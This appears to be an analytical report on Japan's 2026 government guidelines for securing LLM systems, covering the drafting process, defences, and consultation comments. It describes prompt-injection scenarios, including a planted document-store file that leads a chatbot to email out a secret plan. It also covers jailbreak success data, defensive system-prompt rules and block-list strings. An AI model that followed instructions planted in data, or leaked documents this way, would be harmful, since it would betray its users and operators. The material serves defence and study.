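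Harm is harder to compare because the subcommittee did not estimate it. Prompt injection would probably still come first on both criteria, since a successful attack can leak documents or make a connected system delete data. The ranking of denial of service is less certain. It can stop a service or cost its owner money, and Akiyama argued for including it because of this harm. A tampered model may be harder to introduce, but it could affect every product built on it and go unnoticed for a long time. Without an estimate of these effects, a reader cannot tell why denial of service ranks above model tampering.

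The officials had some excuse, because they had too little time for formal scoring and the contractor maintained in October that no general order of priority was possible. It said a public chatbot might need guardrails first, while an internal one using RAG might need checks on its documents. Arai still asked whether the guidelines could rate measures by cost and difficulty. In November he asked Cybozu where it got the risk levels it assigns to individual threats, and said that including such levels would make the guidelines effective. Cybozu's security team had set the levels itself, without an outside standard, which suggests that a rough ranking was feasible. The subcommittee had also made a general ranking of its own by naming two main threats.

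The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation led by Rakuten's founder, Hiroshi Mikitani, commented on the ministry's draft in January 2026. It asked for a clearer reason for selecting only these two threats, and pointed out that AISI had published a comprehensive list of threats in March 2025. It also objected to the low priority given to data poisoning. The draft described checks on training data as sometimes important, depending on the system's purpose, but the association wanted the draft to call them indispensable. It gave the example of an LLM that a mobile-phone company uses internally to run its network, where unreliable data could do great damage even though no outsider can reach the model.

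That example shows that the subcommittee's reasoning leaves out the size of an attack's effects. Access to the prompt is a poor measure of the danger to a closed system with an important job. The ministry later added effects as a criterion by stating that those of its two main threats are also large, but that statement does not compare them with the effects of the other three.

### Agents and the Model Context Protocol

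Near the end of the first meeting, Arai raised the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. He said MCP was spreading even though its checks on who is making a request and what they may do were inadequate. He thought security specialists already agreed on this, so the guidelines should state the risk. An official replied that defences for such new technology were still developing and suggested an appendix. Mori wanted the text to name MCP as future work.

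Later witnesses made the subject look more urgent. Yoichi Takizawa of AWS Japan said that companies had begun to understand and address the risks of simple question-and-answer systems, but that his company could not predict how people would use agents. A programming agent given a very short instruction might change code and return an application that appears to do what the user wanted but does something else. He thought people needed to be able to check important steps. Fukuda asked who would be responsible when an agent went beyond its instructions, and recommended clear roles and audit logs. An official answered that responsibility for harm was outside the project's scope.

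The subcommittee left agents out because it could not yet give a stable account of their particular threats and defences. Its own appendix contains evidence against this view. The appendix summarises OWASP's guide *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which had already classified the threats to agents, including attacks on their memory, tools and cooperation with other agents, and proposed defences. According to a footnote, OWASP published a shorter list of ten leading threats to agents in December 2025, the month of the subcommittee's report. The subcommittee could have included a provisional chapter on agents even though the field was moving quickly.

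The exclusion of agents is also only partial. The main text covers an orchestrator that runs database queries and system commands produced by an LLM, and an agent can cause damage in much the same way. The advice on least privilege and on asking the user before an action therefore applies to agents too. The text lacks advice on memory, long chains of actions and groups of agents. It lists MCP among the technologies that may bring different or more serious threats, and a footnote gives a definition from Anthropic, the AI company that introduced it. The final report omits Arai's specific warning about weak access checks.

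The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the draft seemed to postpone dealing with such technologies, even though companies were already considering practical uses of MCP with agents, and asked for guidance as early as possible. At the sixth meeting, Fukuda had suggested that the guidance also address companies that use AI in future. He said that these companies share responsibility for security because they control access to their own databases, and that agents would make the division of responsibility harder to define. An official said that the secretariat would bear his suggestion in mind.

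### The survey of foreign guidance

The members spent almost no meeting time on guidance from other countries. Mitsui Bussan was due to present its survey on 4 November, but the evidence from companies ran late. An official asked members to email any questions by the end of the week. The published minutes include no such questions, so an outsider cannot tell what the members thought of the survey.

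The final report summarises four documents in an appendix. The first, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, covers risks of every kind, including unfairness and poor explanations as well as attacks, and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The second, OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, lists ten kinds of risk in applications built on LLMs. The third is the British *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which are mainly for providers. The fourth is OWASP's guide to agents.

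OWASP had the most influence on the Japanese text. The subcommittee used OWASP's account of jailbreaking and named the Top 10 as a source for the annex on defences. But the two documents have different priorities. OWASP puts prompt injection first, which supports the Japanese choice, but it puts supply-chain risks third and data and model poisoning fourth. "Unbounded consumption", the category closest to denial of service, comes last. OWASP's order does not measure risk either, but the subcommittee should have explained the difference.

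The American and British government documents had much less effect. The subcommittee outlined their contents in the appendix, mostly as further reading, but did not compare them with its own advice or explain where it differed. It took its two risk criteria from a separate NIST guide. For individual defences, it used technical material from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and academic papers. This makes sense for a text about technical measures, since an engineer cannot learn how to filter a prompt from a risk management framework.

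The selection included nothing from the European Union, although Akiyama had warned at the first meeting that the EU's AI Act used "provider" in a different sense. It also left out the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, which Koji Nakao had recommended to the parent task force in September.

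## What the Japanese guidelines tell developers and providers to do

The main text of the ministry's guidelines describes each measure in a few lines, and the annex explains how to implement them, with diagrams and sample wording. Officials sorted the measures by who has to act. An AI developer can change the model itself through training, but a provider often uses a finished model from another company, as in both of the ministry's worked examples, and can then change only the software and data around it. Five of the six main measures are therefore for providers.

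| Measure | Who takes it | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on safety standards and instruction priority | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions in the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on input prompts | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on outside data | Provider | – | Yes | – |
| Checks on output | Provider | Yes | Yes | – |
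| Limits on the access rights of the orchestrator and RAG | Provider | Yes | Yes | – |

The ministry warns that an empty cell does not necessarily mean no measure exists. This matters most in the last column. In the annex, officials recommend limiting the length of the model's answers to reduce denial-of-service attacks. They list this advice under output checks, but the table leaves that cell blank for this attack. Their advice to limit the number of requests is in a separate passage on ordinary security. A provider who used only the table could miss both recommendations.

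The advice on the three secondary threats is shorter. To counter model extraction, providers should limit requests and switch off outputs they do not need, such as word probabilities. If a service has to show these probabilities, the provider can round them or add random noise. To counter tampered models, the ministry suggests checking whether the base model is trustworthy from its maker's disclosures and perhaps some tests. These checks should catch a careless supplier more easily than an attacker, who can write reassuring documentation.

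### Training by the developer

The developer's measure has two parts, both after the model's initial training. In the first, the developer trains the LLM on safety standards so that it refuses malicious requests, such as requests for help with a crime or for confidential information. The annex names two methods for this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer.

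NII's AnswerCarefully dataset, which the ministry recommends for checking the results, can also serve as training material. According to *AnswerCarefullyデータセット作成* (Suzuki [鈴木], 2025), it consists of 1,800 handwritten questions with reference answers, and version 2 reserves 336 of them for evaluation, six for each of 56 kinds of harm. Most of the questions are simple ones that an ordinary user might think of.

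In the second part, the developer ranks the sources of instructions and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. The system prompt ranks above the user's prompt and outside documents, so the model should ignore a line in a document store file that tells it to drop its rules.

The annex describes lower-ranked instructions as losing their effect under this method, but the main text is more cautious. It warns that attackers write cleverer inputs than ordinary users do, so a developer may need stronger measures or more layers. The caution is justified because the model has learned the ranking from examples, and no separate program enforces it.

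A provider can also weaken this training by accident, so the annex advises providers to mark outside data in the same format the developer used in training. The subcommittee's report pointed to the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and warned that these formats may change between model versions. The ministry leaves each organisation to decide how often to review the measures, taking cost into account, because the right time depends on events such as a change to the base model or new training of the LLM.

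### Restrictions in the system prompt

A provider can write restrictions into the system prompt, which the LLM processes together with the user's input. These make the model more likely to refuse a hostile instruction. The annex suggests telling the model to warn about any attempt to change its role or to override or reveal its instructions. If the chatbot can query a database, the provider might also tell the model to use only certain tables, to read data without changing it, and never to fetch every user's record at once. To help prevent denial of service, one sample line forbids commands that repeat or wait forever.

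The ministry advises providers to forbid the LLM from revealing its system prompt. Because the LLM may reveal it anyway, the ministry also advises keeping API keys (the codes that give a program access to a service) out of the prompt. Providers should store such secrets where the LLM cannot read them directly. The annex recommends a key management system, which cloud companies offer, over environment variables (settings that a program reads from the computer it runs on), because an intruder who breaks into the AI system could steal secrets from those variables.

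### Checks on input, outside data and output

Providers can check text when a prompt arrives, when the system fetches outside data, and when the LLM has written its answer. The annex describes two main methods. A block list compares the text with forbidden strings, and a guardrail LLM, which is a second model, checks it against written criteria. If either finds a problem, the system can refuse the request or delete the offending part of a prompt.

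The ministry's sample block list for prompts includes "drop table", a database command that deletes a table, and the phrase "all users". Under its sample criteria, a guardrail LLM rejects requests to change data, see how the database is organised, or override the instructions. According to a footnote, a block list is simple and fast but may miss new attack patterns. A guardrail LLM can make wrong or inconsistent judgements, and can slow the service because it has to process every prompt. The ministry therefore recommends using both.

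Block lists on input can also miss attacks that contain no database commands, because the LLM in such a system turns ordinary language into commands. An attacker can ask for everybody's records in many ways, and blocking the phrase "all users" would also block harmless questions, such as how to notify all users about maintenance.

The commands that the LLM produces are easier to check because they have a fixed grammar. For tool calls, the annex recommends that the system limit which parameters the LLM can fill in and what values they can take, and that it inspect the finished call before running it.

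To counter indirect prompt injection, a provider should also inspect web pages and files before the LLM reads them, and can restrict the system to trusted sources. The provider can also label the user's question and fetched material separately. In the annex's sample format, each has its own section, and the system prompt tells the LLM to use the fetched material only for reference and to ignore instructions in it. The provider can mark fetched material with a trust level too, such as high for government announcements and low for anonymous message boards.

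The labels do little against direct injection, where the user is the attacker, because the annex describes the user's section as trustworthy and gives it top priority in the answer. Another sample line puts the security policy above both sections. If a provider uses the format without that line, the labels could make a direct attack easier.

The provider checks output for information that should not appear in an answer, such as passwords, home addresses or database table names. The annex does not repeat its warning about errors here, but a guardrail LLM can misjudge answers as well as prompts.

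### Access rights

Access rights set by the principle of least privilege still apply when an attack goes unrecognised. If the orchestrator's database account has read-only access, a command to delete records fails, whatever prompt led to it. Some databases can also restrict an account to particular rows of a table.

The orchestrator can ask the user for permission before it acts. The ministry suggests considering how much the action would affect the user, and says this method is somewhat effective against an attack that makes a browser connect to the attacker's server. The method relies on the user noticing that something is wrong.

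With RAG, the provider also needs to control who can read each document. According to the annex, it can either tag each stored passage with the departments or ranks allowed to read it, or divide the store into separate spaces for each user or group. The provider should also restrict who can add documents, so that an attacker cannot plant a malicious file, and periodically check the store for any that got in anyway.

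### An employee asks for another department's file

The ministry's first worked example is a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents. The company gets the base model from an outside supplier. The likely attacker is an employee, who might try to extract documents through the prompt or add a malicious file to the document store. Officials list the measures for this system but do not trace how a request would pass through them. Readers can do this using the annex's sample tags, such as "Department B only" and "department heads and above".

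Suppose an employee in Department A wants Department B's plan for job cuts. The company has set up every measure except access rights on the document store. The employee words the request as a routine task, asking for a summary of staffing plans across the company.

1. The input check finds no forbidden string. The guardrail LLM reads an ordinary office question and lets it through.
2. The orchestrator searches the whole store and finds Department B's plan, which is highly relevant to the question.
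3. The check on outside data looks for hostile instructions. The plan is a genuine document and contains none, so it passes.
4. The LLM receives the question and the plan. Its safety training does not help much, because summarising a staffing plan is not harmful in itself and the supplier could not have known who may read which file. The system prompt forbids sharing one department's files with another, but the employee has claimed to work in Department B, and the model cannot verify this from the text. It writes the summary.
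5. The output check looks for passwords, personal details and database names. The summary has none of these, and it reaches the employee.

The guardrail LLM might have flagged the question as suspicious, or the answering LLM might have refused. But each layer's decision depended on text, and the employee controlled an important part of that text.

Now suppose the company adds access rights to the store. When the employee logs in, the system records their department and rank in the session. At step 2, the orchestrator searches only for passages whose access list includes the employee's department and whose minimum rank the employee meets. The list for Department B's plan does not include the employee's department, so the search does not return the plan.

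The employee's claim to work in Department B has no effect, because the search takes the department from the session, not the prompt. The employee can still influence which permitted passages the search selects. They can also mislead the LLM, which might generate a plausible but false staffing plan. But the LLM cannot reveal a document it never received, even if the input check fails and the system prompt leaks.

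This protection works only if someone tags the documents correctly and updates the tags when people change jobs. The orchestrator also has to apply the rule itself. If the LLM fills in the user's department, the model's output again determines which documents the user can see. The company also has to keep Department B's files out of fine-tuning data, because a model trained on a document may repeat it to anyone, and tags on the store cannot prevent this. The ministry advises checking fine-tuning data for confidential information, though it says only that this is important in some cases.

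The planted file is harder to defend against. Suppose the employee adds a document with hidden instructions to a part of the store that everyone can read. The head of Department B later asks the chatbot a question, and the search returns both the planted file and the real plan, which the department head is allowed to see. The access rule has worked correctly, but the LLM's input now contains both the secret plan and the hostile instructions. If the LLM can also send email, the instructions might cause it to send the plan outside the department. The provider then has to rely on checking outside data, restricting who can add files, and asking for confirmation before the email is sent.

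David C, an official at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends a stricter rule for such cases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. He credits the rule to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the example, a chatbot that has read a file from Department A could no longer send Department B's documents anywhere. The Japanese annex bases access on who asks the question, regardless of who wrote the retrieved text. The stricter rule would be safer, but it would make a company-wide chatbot much less useful, because many answers draw on documents by several people.

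### What limits do to the cost of denial of service

The cost of a denial-of-service attack on a service that pays for its LLM by use is roughly

cost = requests × tokens per request × price per token.

Model companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. An attacker can increase both the number of requests and the number of tokens in each request. The provider can cap the requests with a rate limit, and the tokens by limiting the length of prompts and answers.

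The ministry gives no figures, so the ones below are illustrative. They assume a single price of ¥1,000 per million tokens, although real prices usually differ for input and output. Without limits, the attacker sends 6,000 requests an hour from one account, each using 100,000 tokens. The rate limit allows 600 requests an hour. The length limits allow 2,000 tokens for the user's prompt and 1,000 for the answer. The system's own instructions and the documents it retrieves add at most 5,000, so each request uses at most 8,000 tokens.

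| Limits in place (illustrative) | Requests per hour | Tokens per request | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 100,000 | ¥600,000 |
| Rate limit only | 600 | 100,000 | ¥60,000 |
| Length limits only | 6,000 | 8,000 | ¥48,000 |
| Both | 600 | 8,000 | ¥4,800 |

The rate limit cuts the cost to a tenth and the length limits cut it to about a twelfth. Because the terms multiply, the limits together reduce the cost by a factor of 125. An attacker cannot exceed the resulting ceiling, whatever wording they use, while the system prompt's request not to run endless commands doesn't guarantee a limit.

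The ceiling applies per account, so an attacker with 50 accounts could still cost the provider ¥240,000 an hour. The service therefore also needs a limit on its total use, but an attacker could use up that limit and leave nothing for genuine customers. Tools can raise the cost further. If one request can make the orchestrator call the LLM 20 times, the cost for one account rises from ¥4,800 to ¥96,000 an hour, so the provider needs to limit the number of calls as well.

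Strict limits also affect honest users. Someone who wants a summary of a long contract may need far more than 2,000 tokens, so a provider has to choose limits that suit the service.

### Why the ministry asks for several measures

Because of the nature of AI, the ministry does not expect any one measure, or even the full set, to remove these threats completely. It therefore asks developers and providers to combine several measures to lower the risk, and to use red teaming to find new threats and check that their defences work.

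David C gave a fuller explanation on the NCSC's website on 8 December 2025, three days after the subcommittee's last meeting. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far.

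He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. He called LLMs "inherently confusable" and advised reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. Three of the Japanese guidelines' main methods are training a model to rank instructions, marking outside data and detecting attacks, and all three try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He did not dismiss these methods, and noted that marking data can make an attack harder, but he was wary of block lists because an attacker can rephrase a request endlessly. He also warned readers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

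The two texts largely agree on the facts. The ministry's is less helpful on priorities because it does not rank its six measures, while David C puts most weight on non-LLM safeguards that restrict what the system can do. In the Japanese list, those are access rights, checks on tool calls, and limits on length and requests. A company with little time should probably start with them. David C also advised that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM, which the Japanese guidelines do not mention.

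An extra layer of defence adds less protection when it misses the same attacks as the existing layers. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 20 per cent of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 4 per cent of attacks get past both, but if the same attacks fool both filters, 20 per cent do. Two guardrails built on similar LLMs may well miss the same attacks, so a provider gains more from adding a different kind of defence, such as an access rule.

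### Tests of prompt filters

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 support the ministry's caution about filters, although few measured complete products. The clearest result for Japanese companies is that existing filter models do poorly on attacks in Japanese, as Hayashi, Ishiguro and colleagues (2025) reported in *Development of Prompt Attack Data Collection Application for LLMs and Analysis*. They gave 762 harmful prompts from AnswerCarefully to Llama Guard 2, a filter model from Meta, and it caught 225, or about 30 per cent.

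That is a low rate, particularly for fairly simple questions. But the prompts tested whether the filter recognised harmful subjects, not injected instructions. The test covered only one model, and Hayashi and colleagues had a reason to look for a gap because they planned to help develop a filter for Japanese. A company should test its own filter in Japanese before trusting English results, but it should not assume that the filter misses 70 per cent of attacks. The ministry recommends red teaming in general but does not mention this language problem.

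Conversations of several turns create another difficulty. *JMT-Safety* (2026), by 五十里, 福田 and colleagues, tested LLMs in Japanese and found harmful replies up to about 3.9 times as often in these conversations as in single exchanges. Koki Wataoka, a co-author, served on the subcommittee. The study did not measure filters.

Filters may also struggle with conversations. In *マルチターン対話における人手レッドチーミングと自動レッドチーミングの比較*, 瀬光, 中山 and colleagues (2026) collected attacks that people had carried out over several turns, then sent only the last message of each attack to the model in a new session. Many of the attacks depended on the earlier messages, so a filter that checks one prompt at a time would see only part of such an attack. The ministry's annex mentions attacks over several turns in a footnote, where it suggests limiting the number of exchanges.

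Block lists are hard to scale. The dataset that accompanies *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on LLMs and defences against them, contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Many may be variants of the same idea, but a list of exact strings has to include each variant to block it. The dataset also has more than a million harmless prompts, which researchers need to measure how often a filter refuses legitimate requests. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, also includes ordinary prompts, without which a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score.

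### The 58,000 recorded attacks

The ministry reports about 58,000 recorded attempts and 8,911 successes in NII's game Ailbreak. This is a success rate of 15 per cent, which a reader could mistake for the chance of breaking into a typical chatbot.

Hayashi and colleagues, who built the game, collected 58,085 attempts from 1,212 players in 61 days, from November 2024 to January 2025. Players wrote prompts of up to 100 characters to try to make an LLM do something it was supposed to refuse. The game had 15 stages, covering five categories of harm at three levels of difficulty. Its designers made stages harder by changing the system prompt and used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, throughout.

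The 15 per cent figure therefore describes one small model in a game whose designers had adjusted the rules to make it beatable. A commercial service may use a different model, filters and access rights. Its attackers can also write long prompts and plant hostile files, which the game's players could not do.

The overall rate also depends on which stages people chose to play.

| Category | Attempts | Success rate | How the game decided success |
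|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 25,677 | 7.13% | Matching text against a list |
| Information leaks | 17,844 | 14.45% | Matching text against a list |
| Misinformation | 5,771 | 23.31% | Judgement by an LLM |
| Risks of conversation with AI | 5,058 | 33.75% | Judgement by an LLM |
| Bias, discrimination and offensive content | 3,735 | 38.80% | Judgement by an LLM |

Almost three-quarters of the attempts fell in the two categories with the lowest success rates. If players had divided their attempts evenly among the five categories, with the same success rate in each, the overall rate would have been about 23 per cent.

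Hayashi and colleagues concluded from these results that judgement by an LLM is not enough alone, because attacks succeeded less often where the game matched text instead. This is weak evidence for comparing the two methods, since each category used only one of them and the difference could come from the subject of the attack. An LLM judge may also count a reply as a success when a stricter judge would not.

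AISI makes a similar point about scoring in its 2026 slides on jailbreak benchmarks. Many evaluations count an attack as successful whenever the model does not refuse, even if its response gives the attacker nothing useful. Two testers using different scoring rules could therefore attack the same product with the same prompts and publish different success rates.

A success rate per attempt can also make a system look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some defences stop every version of an attack, but a provider still needs to know how well a system withstands repeated attempts.

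The game's records are more useful as test material. A provider could run the successful prompts against its own chatbot, with its own filters and access rights in place, and count how many still work. When the ministry published the guidelines, AISI and NII were still working on a common safety benchmark for LLMs. In May 2026, *LLM勉強会 安全性WGの取り組み* (Suzuki 鈴木, 2026) presented what appears to be that work under the name JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI.

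## From expert report to draft and final guidelines

The guidelines began as slides that secretariat officials gave the subcommittee on 21 November 2025. The slides outlined the subcommittee's own report, with the chapters, threats and measures already in place. Four months later, MIC published much the same text as its guidelines.

| Date | Document | Owner of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Outline and list of issues | The secretariat |
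| 5 December | Draft report for the last meeting | The subcommittee |
| 25 December | Final report | The subcommittee |
| 25 December | Draft guidelines | MIC |
| 26 December to 29 January 2026 | Consultation on the draft guidelines | MIC |
| 27 March | Guidelines and replies to comments | MIC |

In the introduction to their final report, the subcommittee members offered a draft and said they expected MIC to base its guidelines on it. The ministry could have departed from the draft, but officials from the same office handled every version. The handover on 25 December mainly moved responsibility for the wording from the members to the ministry.

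### From questions to statements

In the outline, officials phrased many of their proposals as questions, such as whether it would be useful to recommend certain datasets. By 5 December, most of these questions had become statements. The four chapters, two main threats, three secondary threats, six measures and two example chatbots all remained.

The draft report also added the detailed annexes, a definition of MCP and a passage on red teaming, which officials had mentioned in the outline only in a note recommending AISI's guide. It also included the figures from NII's game Ailbreak, although NII's witness did not speak until the meeting where the draft was presented. His doubts about the AnswerCarefully dataset came too late for that draft and led to no changes in the next version.

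In the outline, officials wrote that a company that took the measures and managed its data properly would "in most cases" meet the secrecy condition for trade secrets in the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The draft report strengthened this claim by leaving out "in most cases". The final report weakened it by specifying that the company must properly manage the data it wants to keep secret, and a footnote adds that the data must also be useful and not publicly known.

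During the consultation, Toshiba asked whether the measures were now a requirement for legal protection. The ministry replied that they were not, and that taking them was only one factor that could help meet the secrecy condition. It did not announce a change to the passage, so a company that reads the guidelines without the replies may conclude that the measures are required.

### Changes after the last meeting

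The subcommittee did not meet again after 5 December. Its members must have settled the remaining changes at that meeting or in private afterwards.

The draft report still listed the "sponge attack" as the second main threat. The final report replaced this with the wider term "denial of service", a change close to what Mitsuaki Akiyama of NTT had argued for in October.

Nobody updated the table of measures to match the annex. The table's row for denial of service has the same three ticks that officials gave sponge attacks in the outline, which predates the annex. This is probably why the row omits the limit on answer length that the annex recommends.

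The example of indirect prompt injection also changed. The outline and the draft report used an academic paper with a hidden line telling an AI reviewer to give only positive comments. The final report instead uses the web page that tricks a fact-checking AI. It doesn't explain the change, but far more companies use AI to read web pages than to review papers.

The advice on suspicious text became stricter between the draft and the final report. The draft allowed providers to rewrite hostile instructions to make them ineffective. One example in its annex deleted the words telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions but left the hostile instruction itself in the prompt, in the hope that the model would refuse it. The main text of the final report lists two options for a user's prompt, deleting part of it or refusing to process it, and only refusal for outside data.

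Another late change weakened the advice. The draft listed control of access rights among the measures for both example chatbots, but the final report lists it only for the internal one. The members may have been matching the text to the public chatbot's diagram, because officials had left access rights out of that diagram in the outline. Least privilege still matters for the public chatbot because, although it retrieves only public information, its orchestrator runs a tool on the internet. The remaining measures depend largely on a model or a filter judging text correctly.

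### From the report to the ministry's draft

MIC released its draft guidelines on the same day as the report and seems to have changed the report's main text very little. Commenters cited page numbers for seven sections of the draft's second and third chapters, and all seven match the report's. The sentences they quoted, such as those on checking training data, also match.

The differences are mostly in arrangement. The ministry moved the warning about AI agents and MCP from the report's last chapter to an opening section on background, and put the detailed measures and the material on image classifiers into a separate annex. Some of the references appear only in the report. When Toshiba asked for the evidence behind each measure, officials replied that the subcommittee's report listed part of the literature.

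The ministry was also vaguer about later updates. The members had suggested that MIC supplement the guidelines when necessary, after a subcommittee review. In its replies to the consultation, the ministry promised to monitor new threats and consider a response when necessary, but did not mention a subcommittee review.

### The 134 comments and the replies

The consultation ran over the New Year holiday and drew submissions from 38 individuals and 14 organisations. Officials split these into 134 numbered comments, of which 84 came from the organisations, including 17 from Fujitsu. One individual complained that a checkbox on the online form worked in Edge but not in Firefox or Chrome.

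The ministry did not sort its replies into categories. In the count below, "declined" means officials said the draft would not change, or answered the main request only by explaining the existing text. "Noted" means they accepted the comment as an opinion or promised to consider it, without announcing a change.

| Reply | Organisations | Individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change announced | 10 | 4 | 14 |
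| Noted | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Declined | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| No reply published | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 84 | 50 | 134 |

The commenter in the row without a reply had asked the ministry not to publish the comment.

A reply of "noted" often amounts to a refusal. In 13 of those 93 replies, officials also cited their definition of security, usually to explain why a request was out of scope. Others contain only a stock phrase, *go-iken to shite uketamawarimasu*, roughly "we accept this as an opinion", including the reply to an individual who warned that "humanity is done for" if measures are half-hearted.

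The 14 successful comments led to 12 separate edits.

| Place | Edit | Requested by |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Footnote on threats from human error, such as wrong settings | PwC Consulting |
| Main text | Outside connections and types of user given as factors in how likely an incident is | PwC Consulting |
| Main text | "Should not be output" replaces "should not be disclosed" | An individual |
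| Main text | Footnote on poisoned RAG data | Fujitsu, Salesforce |
| Main text | Footnote on red teaming as a test of defences already in place | Cisco |
| Main text | Footnote directing readers to the annex | Cisco, MOTEX |
| Annex | Supervised fine-tuning named as a training method | An individual |
| Annex | Correction to the diagram on system prompts | PwC Consulting |
| Annex | The term "LLM as a Judge" removed | An individual |
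| Annex | Key management systems preferred to environment variables | PwC Consulting |
| Annex | Requests for a user's permission to reflect the effect on the user | NACS, an individual |
| Annex | OWASP added to the list of information sources | Fujitsu |

Four of the six edits to the main text are footnotes, and several commenters got less than they wanted. PwC Consulting asked the ministry to treat human error as a major threat. Cisco wanted providers to be required to test their defences continuously. Fujitsu described keyword stuffing, in which an attacker fills a document with search terms so that a RAG system keeps retrieving it, but the new footnote mentions only poisoned data in general.

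The draft annex had a weakness: it listed environment variables first among places to keep secrets such as API keys. PwC Consulting quoted OWASP's warning that other programs can generally read these variables and that they may end up in logs. The ministry reversed the order and added its own warning about theft.

The draft described the contents of a document store as something that "should not be disclosed". One individual commented that a company accused of copyright infringement could cite the guidelines to avoid showing its data to the copyright holder. In response, the ministry changed "disclosed" to "output", which limits the sentence to what the model puts in its answers. It did not give the clearer reason for secrecy that the commenter had asked for.

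Officials used one edit to answer two nearly opposite concerns. NACS wanted a stronger recommendation that systems ask users before acting, especially before connecting to an outside site or sending information. It also wanted asking first to become the rule for payments and contracts if AI systems start to handle them. An individual warned that people who have to approve every action get tired and stop checking. The new wording tells providers to consider how much an action would affect the user. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves each provider to decide whether a payment needs approval.

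### Requests that the ministry set aside

NACS made nine comments, but only the one on permission led to an edit. It wanted minimum measures to be compulsory for everyone and advanced measures to be compulsory for important services in government, medicine and finance. The ministry replied that it would refer to the suggestion when considering future policy, but did not argue for or against it.

Officials answered several of the association's other requests, including those for advice on warnings and help desks, by pointing out that the guidelines were for developers and providers. This does not explain why guidelines for providers should leave out what providers tell their customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) Japan also asked that developers and providers inform users about a system's functions, limits and risks, so this was not only a consumer concern.

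Some individuals also supported NACS on binding rules. One wanted the government either to require companies to take the measures or to publish a list of AI services that met the guidelines. Another predicted that most people would ignore guidelines without penalties. The ministry noted both comments.

The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE) also made nine comments, none of which changed the text. It asked for regular updates and for continued work with industry to collect useful measures and examples. The ministry promised only to watch developments and respond when necessary. It made a similar promise when JANE asked for early advice on MCP and AI agents, and explained that the guidelines covered attacks on AI systems.

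Five organisations raised the subject of agents: JANE, Cisco, Fujitsu, Palo Alto Networks and PwC Consulting. Cisco called the exclusion of agents a logical contradiction because the ministry itself had described them as a source of new threats. It argued that the ministry's system diagram could already accommodate an agent if the results from outside tools went back to the orchestrator in a loop. In a reply to Fujitsu, officials said that an orchestrator follows a plan defined in advance, while an agent makes decisions and acts autonomously to reach a goal. Although the definitions are clear, a company will find it hard to apply them to a product that follows a fixed plan for some tasks and makes its own for others.

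Artists and other critics of generative AI were the largest group with a shared complaint. Sixteen consecutive comments, all from individuals, concerned the passage on data poisoning. The ministry gave essentially the same reply to 13 of them and to one comment on the annex, refusing to rule on which acts count as attacks. According to one individual, the consultation instructions said that the number of identical comments would not be taken into account. That rule is reasonable, because a consultation is not a vote. But the ministry could have added a footnote about self-defence, as it did for other points, without settling any legal question.

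### Did companies tilt the text?

AWS Japan and Rakuten gave evidence in the autumn and then commented on the draft. NTT, SB Intuitions and Preferred Networks gave evidence and each had an employee among the members. Companies therefore had a say at every stage, which could have improved the text or biased it towards their interests.

The argument for involving the companies is that officials cannot write instructions for engineers without help from people who run AI systems. The annex to the draft report supports this. For practical measures, it cites an AWS article on restrictions in system prompts, a Microsoft article on neutralising instructions in outside data, and an NTT paper on checking tool calls and asking users for permission. The citations may have come from the contractor's research rather than the companies' testimony, but either way the ministry was using industry's knowledge.

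But outsiders also supplied such knowledge. The warning about environment variables came from a consulting company that had no seat on the subcommittee and gave no evidence to it. A ministry can therefore get some of this expertise from a consultation, but only after much of the text is fixed.

The argument against involving companies is that they will favour light duties and their own products. Three features of the guidelines suit industry. The measures are only examples, the guidelines treat checks on training data as important only in some cases, and companies may consider cost when deciding how often to review their defences. All three were already in the outline, which officials wrote after hearing from the companies.

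The edits after the consultation show no favour to the companies that had given evidence. AWS Japan made four comments, Rakuten made three, and JANE, which is led by Rakuten's founder, made nine. None of the 16 led to a change. This does not prove that the ministry resisted them, because at the average rate for organisations, 16 comments would have produced only about two changes. Rakuten's three comments also repeat JANE's almost word for word, so the number of independent comments is even smaller.

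AWS Japan argued that the draft put too much responsibility on developers and providers, and wanted a model for sharing it with users. Officials answered that the guidelines did not assign responsibility for threats. AWS also asked the ministry to acknowledge that nobody can eliminate all risk, which the text already did. Rakuten and JANE wanted stricter language on checking training data, but the ministry refused because the need for checks depended on a system's purpose.

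Companies that sell security products or services did not get them into the text. The ministry left out Cisco's own security framework, which Cisco had repeatedly recommended, and a line MOTEX wanted saying that assessments by security vendors are effective. The edit on key management systems may benefit cloud companies that offer them, such as AWS, but PwC Consulting requested it, not AWS.

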